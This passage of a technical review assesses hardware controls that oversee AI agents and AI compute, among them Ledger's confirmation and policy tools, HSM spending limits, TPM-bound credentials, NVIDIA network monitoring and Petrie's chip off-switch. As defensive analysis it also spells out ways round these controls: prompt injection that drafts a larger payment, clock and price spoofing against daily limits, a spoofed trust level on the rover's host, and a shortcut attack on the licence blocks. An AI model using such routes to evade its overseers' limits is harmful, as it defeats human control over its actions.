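Oktenli had already published an authority scheme for a small wheeled robot, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), in March. The scheme lowers the rover's authority when its sensors become unreliable. A program combines their readings into a trust score τ between 0 and 1. Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a proposal to the research agency DARPA, gives the formula for authority as

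*A* = *A*<sub>base</sub> × *G*(τ) × *D*(Δτ) × τ

where *G* depends on the level of trust and *D* dampens the result when trust changes. The result places the rover in one of four levels. At A3 it drives itself at full speed, at A2 it is limited to half speed, and at A1 it returns home at a quarter of full speed. At A0 the motors are off, which is safe for a rover on the ground.

The project's web page, also titled *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, adds rules to stop the authority level from switching back and forth rapidly. Authority falls when trust drops below 0.6 and rises only when trust exceeds 0.8. The rover can also change level no more than twice in any ten seconds. Taken literally, this last rule is a mistake, because if trust collapsed and the rover went from A3 to A2 and then to A1 within two seconds, it would have to wait another eight seconds before it could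 switch off its motors. The limit should apply only to increases in authority.

A Raspberry Pi 5, the rover's main computer, calculates the trust score and the authority level. A separate microcontroller drives the motors and contains the command gate, which checks and clamps commands and halts the rover when they stop arriving. The rover also has an ATECC608B secure element, a version of the chip that Junaid timed, but the parts list describes it only as key storage.

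The gate is on separate hardware, but the authority state is on the host, so an intruder who controls the Raspberry Pi can report full trust and level A3 whatever the sensors measure. The microcontroller can still enforce fixed speed limits and timeouts. To resist this attacker, it would also have to store a maximum level that only a signed message from the operator could raise. Oktenli designed the scheme mainly for faulty or deceived sensors, and the existing arrangement makes sense against those.

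The results so far come from simulation. Across 350 runs in seven fault scenarios, Oktenli reports that 3.4% of actions were unsafe with the proposed system, compared with 42.3% with a simple on-off threshold and 18.7% with Simplex, an established method that switches to a simpler, trusted controller. For the planned physical tests, Oktenli defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current authority level. If the simulations used the same definition, the comparison favoured the proposed system, which is built to enforce those limits.

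Oktenli also wrote the rules in the specification language TLA+ and used a program to check eight safety properties across 48,751 states. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the check doesn't cover the code on the two boards.

In March the rover was still being assembled. The DARPA proposal, which is undated, describes it as operational and plans 75 physical runs, 15 in each of five scenarios, but reports no physical results. The web page had specified at least 30 trials of each experiment. One of the proposal's hypotheses allows the real rover up to three times the simulated rate of unsafe actions, so a rover that acted unsafely 10% of the time could meet it. None of the five scenarios involves an intruder with access to the Raspberry Pi.

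### A person confirms each payment

Companies that sell hardware for AI agents have mostly started with payments, where a blockchain already rejects transactions that lack a valid signature. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, connected its agents to Ledger's hardware wallets in March 2026. The agent looks for trades and prepares transactions through a command-line program. According to MoonPay (2026), the user then approves each transaction on the Ledger device, including transfers, swaps between currencies and moves between blockchains.

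The private key is in hardware, but MoonPay's announcement describes no spending limit. The person with the device decides on each payment, so the agent can make only as many as that person is willing to confirm. This works for a few trades a week but not for an agent that trades every few minutes.

Ledger has since added a queue, called Agent Intent, for agents that run on remote machines. The agent submits a proposed transaction, and the owner reviews it later on the device's screen. According to Ledger's developer documentation, every transaction from its agent tools needs physical confirmation, and the tools are in early development.

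One of its suggested requests is to find the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon for under $300. The $300 limit is only in the instruction to the agent. If a malicious web page caused the agent to draft a $450 payment, the device would show $450, and the owner would have to remember the limit and refuse.

Owners can also use the device to encrypt their agents' API keys, according to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions*. An API key is a string that works like a password for a program. Encryption protects only the stored copy, because the agent's program has the key in memory once the owner decrypts it.

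Ledger (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents took part in a private preview before the toolkit opened to other developers in June. This suggests the tools were usable, but it is weak evidence about security unless some participants tried to get around the confirmation step.

### Spending limits inside an HSM

Ledger's planned Agent Policies would let an agent make some payments without asking. Ledger's April roadmap, *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026), gives the example of a $500 daily limit. An HSM would enforce the limit and send anything above it to a person for approval. This design is much closer to the drone's secure element than a confirmation button is, because the device itself applies the limit.

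The design is based on Ledger's existing product for companies. In Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), company executive Ian Rogers explains that people use Ledger devices to set a policy in an HSM, which signs only transactions that meet the policy. A policy can depend on the amount, the recipient or the time of day. It can also require several signatures, such as three of five, including the finance director's.

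A daily limit needs a running total that survives a restart and a clock that the agent can't influence. Unlike a lease, a daily allowance refills at midnight, so an attacker gains by moving the clock forward, releasing another $500 at each false midnight. Even with a perfect clock, an agent could spend $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01. A limit over any 24-hour period would prevent this but would require storing the time of each recent payment.

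To enforce a limit in dollars, the HSM also needs the current dollar price of any currency whose value fluctuates. If it accepts that price from the agent's computer, an intruder can report a tenth of the true value and spend $5,000 under the $500 limit. The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each currency in its own units.

Ledger scheduled Agent Policies for the third quarter of 2026 and in July invited customers to ask about early access. SiliconANGLE (2026) also listed them among the later releases. Ledger's developer documentation explains how to use Agent Intent but doesn't mention Agent Policies, so it is unclear whether ordinary customers can use them yet.

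ProvenRun, a competitor, takes the same approach further. *The HSM Is Step One* claims that the company's platform can run policy engines and approval procedures as isolated programs on a formally verified kernel. If this is true, a bug in one program shouldn't expose another program's keys. The customer would still have to show that the policy program itself is correct.

### Approval keys, bound credentials and a separate monitor

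IBM, the login company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico have a joint design for agents that do ordinary office work, in which a person approves an agent's action with a hardware key. A YubiKey signs a random challenge after its owner touches the key. The signature also covers the identity of the service, so a false website can't reuse it. But an ordinary YubiKey has no screen, so, like the safety officer's smart card, it can't show its owner what they are approving. The list of actions that need approval also has to be kept on a server, where an administrator can change it.

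Keycard and Smallstep bind an agent's credentials to its device to guard against theft. The private key stays in a chip such as the computer's TPM, so someone who copies the agent's files can't log in from elsewhere. This is useful protection against an attack like Storm-0558. It does little to restrain the agent on the original machine, which can use the credential as often as the service permits, so any limit on the agent has to be set at the service.

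NVIDIA monitors agents from a network processor, a small computer on the server's network card. It has its own memory and operating system, so an agent that takes over the server doesn't automatically control the monitor. Monitoring alone doesn't block anything, but the server's network traffic passes through this processor, so the owner could also use it to filter outgoing requests. The processor would have to interpret the requests, which is difficult when the agent encrypts them. It can't block actions that stay inside the server.

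Outside researchers have attacked YubiKeys in EUCLEAK and TPMs in *TPM-FAIL*. Their results concern the chips and don't establish whether the agent services built around them are secure.

### Chips that need permission to run

Other proposals would limit the processors that AI systems run on, whichever agent is using them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI accelerator, a processor specialised for AI. Each block would perform a simple but essential step in the chip's work, such as sending a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address, and would work only while it had an allowance.

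1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a national regulator.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuit and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

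The blocks therefore count uses and have no clock. Petrie's "daily" licence allows the number of operations that a busy chip performs in a day. For a block that performs 1.5 billion operations a second, that is 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which fits in a 47-bit counter. The same licence lasts two days on a chip that runs at half speed, and a chip that sits idle with its power on keeps its allowance indefinitely.

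A count of operations is the right measure for a regulator that wants to limit the total computing a stolen chip can do. It is less suitable for ending all use by a certain date, because an authoriser that stopped issuing licences after discovering a dangerous AI system would have to wait for every chip to use up its allowance. Petrie accepts such a delay because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in a hidden, shielded location.

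The design guards against rollback because the allowance disappears when the power goes off, leaving no saved record for an attacker to restore, and the old licence doesn't match the new nonce. However, every power cut requires a new licence. Petrie suggests emergency channels for delivering it, including satellite links and hand-carried storage devices.

The gate is also unusually close to the computation it controls. An attacker can't route a calculation around the blocks if every path through the chip passes through several of them, and Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every path does. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

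Petrie's main argument for using so many blocks is that an attacker with a laser or a circuit-editing tool would have to defeat thousands of them without damaging the adjacent logic, whereas one successful attack is enough to defeat a single security chip. The blocks in the main design also store no secrets, so a side-channel attack could not extract any. The design is meant to stop an organisation with a billion dollars from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats stopping a state as a more ambitious goal.

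This argument is convincing against attacks that have to be repeated for each block, but a design flaw in one block would be present in every copy. Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could also license every chip that contains the matching public key, which can't be replaced because it is part of the circuit. If the authoriser lost its private key, those chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends protecting the key with HSMs and a quorum, keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also proposes mixing several types of block on each chip.

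One of those types uses no cryptography and appears weaker than Petrie calculates. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and the licence consists of those 50 bits. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker who has saved them all may know half the secret bits. A typical nonce would then select 25 unknown bits, and Petrie estimates that trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

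The attacker can wait for a nonce that is easier than the typical one. About one in 6,500 requires no more than 12 unknown bits. If the block issues a new nonce every second, the attacker can expect one of these in less than two hours and then needs at most 4,096 guesses, which take a little over an hour. The attack then takes about three hours instead of a year, and the attacker could work on many blocks at once. A strict limit on new nonces would help if switching the chip off and on didn't reset it.

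Petrie reports no prototype. Chip designers would have to add the blocks to a future product, and new chips would take years to replace those already in use. He had earlier proposed a faster route that uses firmware and the security hardware already in chips, but he regards it as more vulnerable because one successful physical attack could defeat it. In both designs, a licence lets the chip run, with no check on what it runs. Petrie mentions licences for particular AI models only as future work.

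### The six conditions applied

No one appears to have published an independent test of *BLADE-AGENT-HSM*, the rover scheme or Petrie's blocks. Ledger and MoonPay cite no independent tests of their agent tools. In the table, "old state" refers to rollback of the authority state, and "rules" refers to who can change the limits.

| Design | Key | Old state | Time | Rules | Gate | Attacker | Evidence |
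|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE-AGENT-HSM | In the device, on paper | Registers reset at restart; needs a permanent counter | No expiry among the five facts | Whoever can approve new register values | Software shim; weak if on the host | Unknown without hardware | Author's emulator |
| Rover scheme | In a secure element, separate from the authority level | Host can rewrite the level | Timeouts in the motor microcontroller | Whoever controls the main computer | Motor microcontroller | Sensor faults; fails at level 2 | Author's simulations; no physical results |
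| MoonPay with Ledger; Agent Intent | In the Ledger device | No stored allowance | Not needed; a person approves each transaction | The device's owner | Blockchain, for direct transfers | Level 2, if the owner reads the screen | Companies' own accounts |
| Ledger Agent Policies | In an HSM | Daily total must survive restarts | Clock must not jump forward | People who set the policy | Blockchain, for direct transfers | Depends on the HSM | Announcements; release unclear |
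| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico | In the YubiKey | Depends on the server | Depends on the server | The server's administrator | The service, if it requires approval | Intruder can alter what the owner reads | Outside tests of YubiKeys only |
| Keycard and Smallstep | In a chip such as a TPM | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | The service's administrator | The service that accepts the credential | Stops copying; the agent can still use the key | Outside tests of TPMs only |
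| NVIDIA monitoring | Not its purpose | Kept off the host | Can use its own clock | The processor's administrator | Network traffic, if set to block | Level 2, if the host can't reconfigure it | Not established |
| Petrie's off-switch | Authoriser's key is off the chip | Allowance disappears without power | Counts operations | Holders of the authoriser's key | The chip's own logic | Designed for level 4 | Analysis on paper; no prototype |
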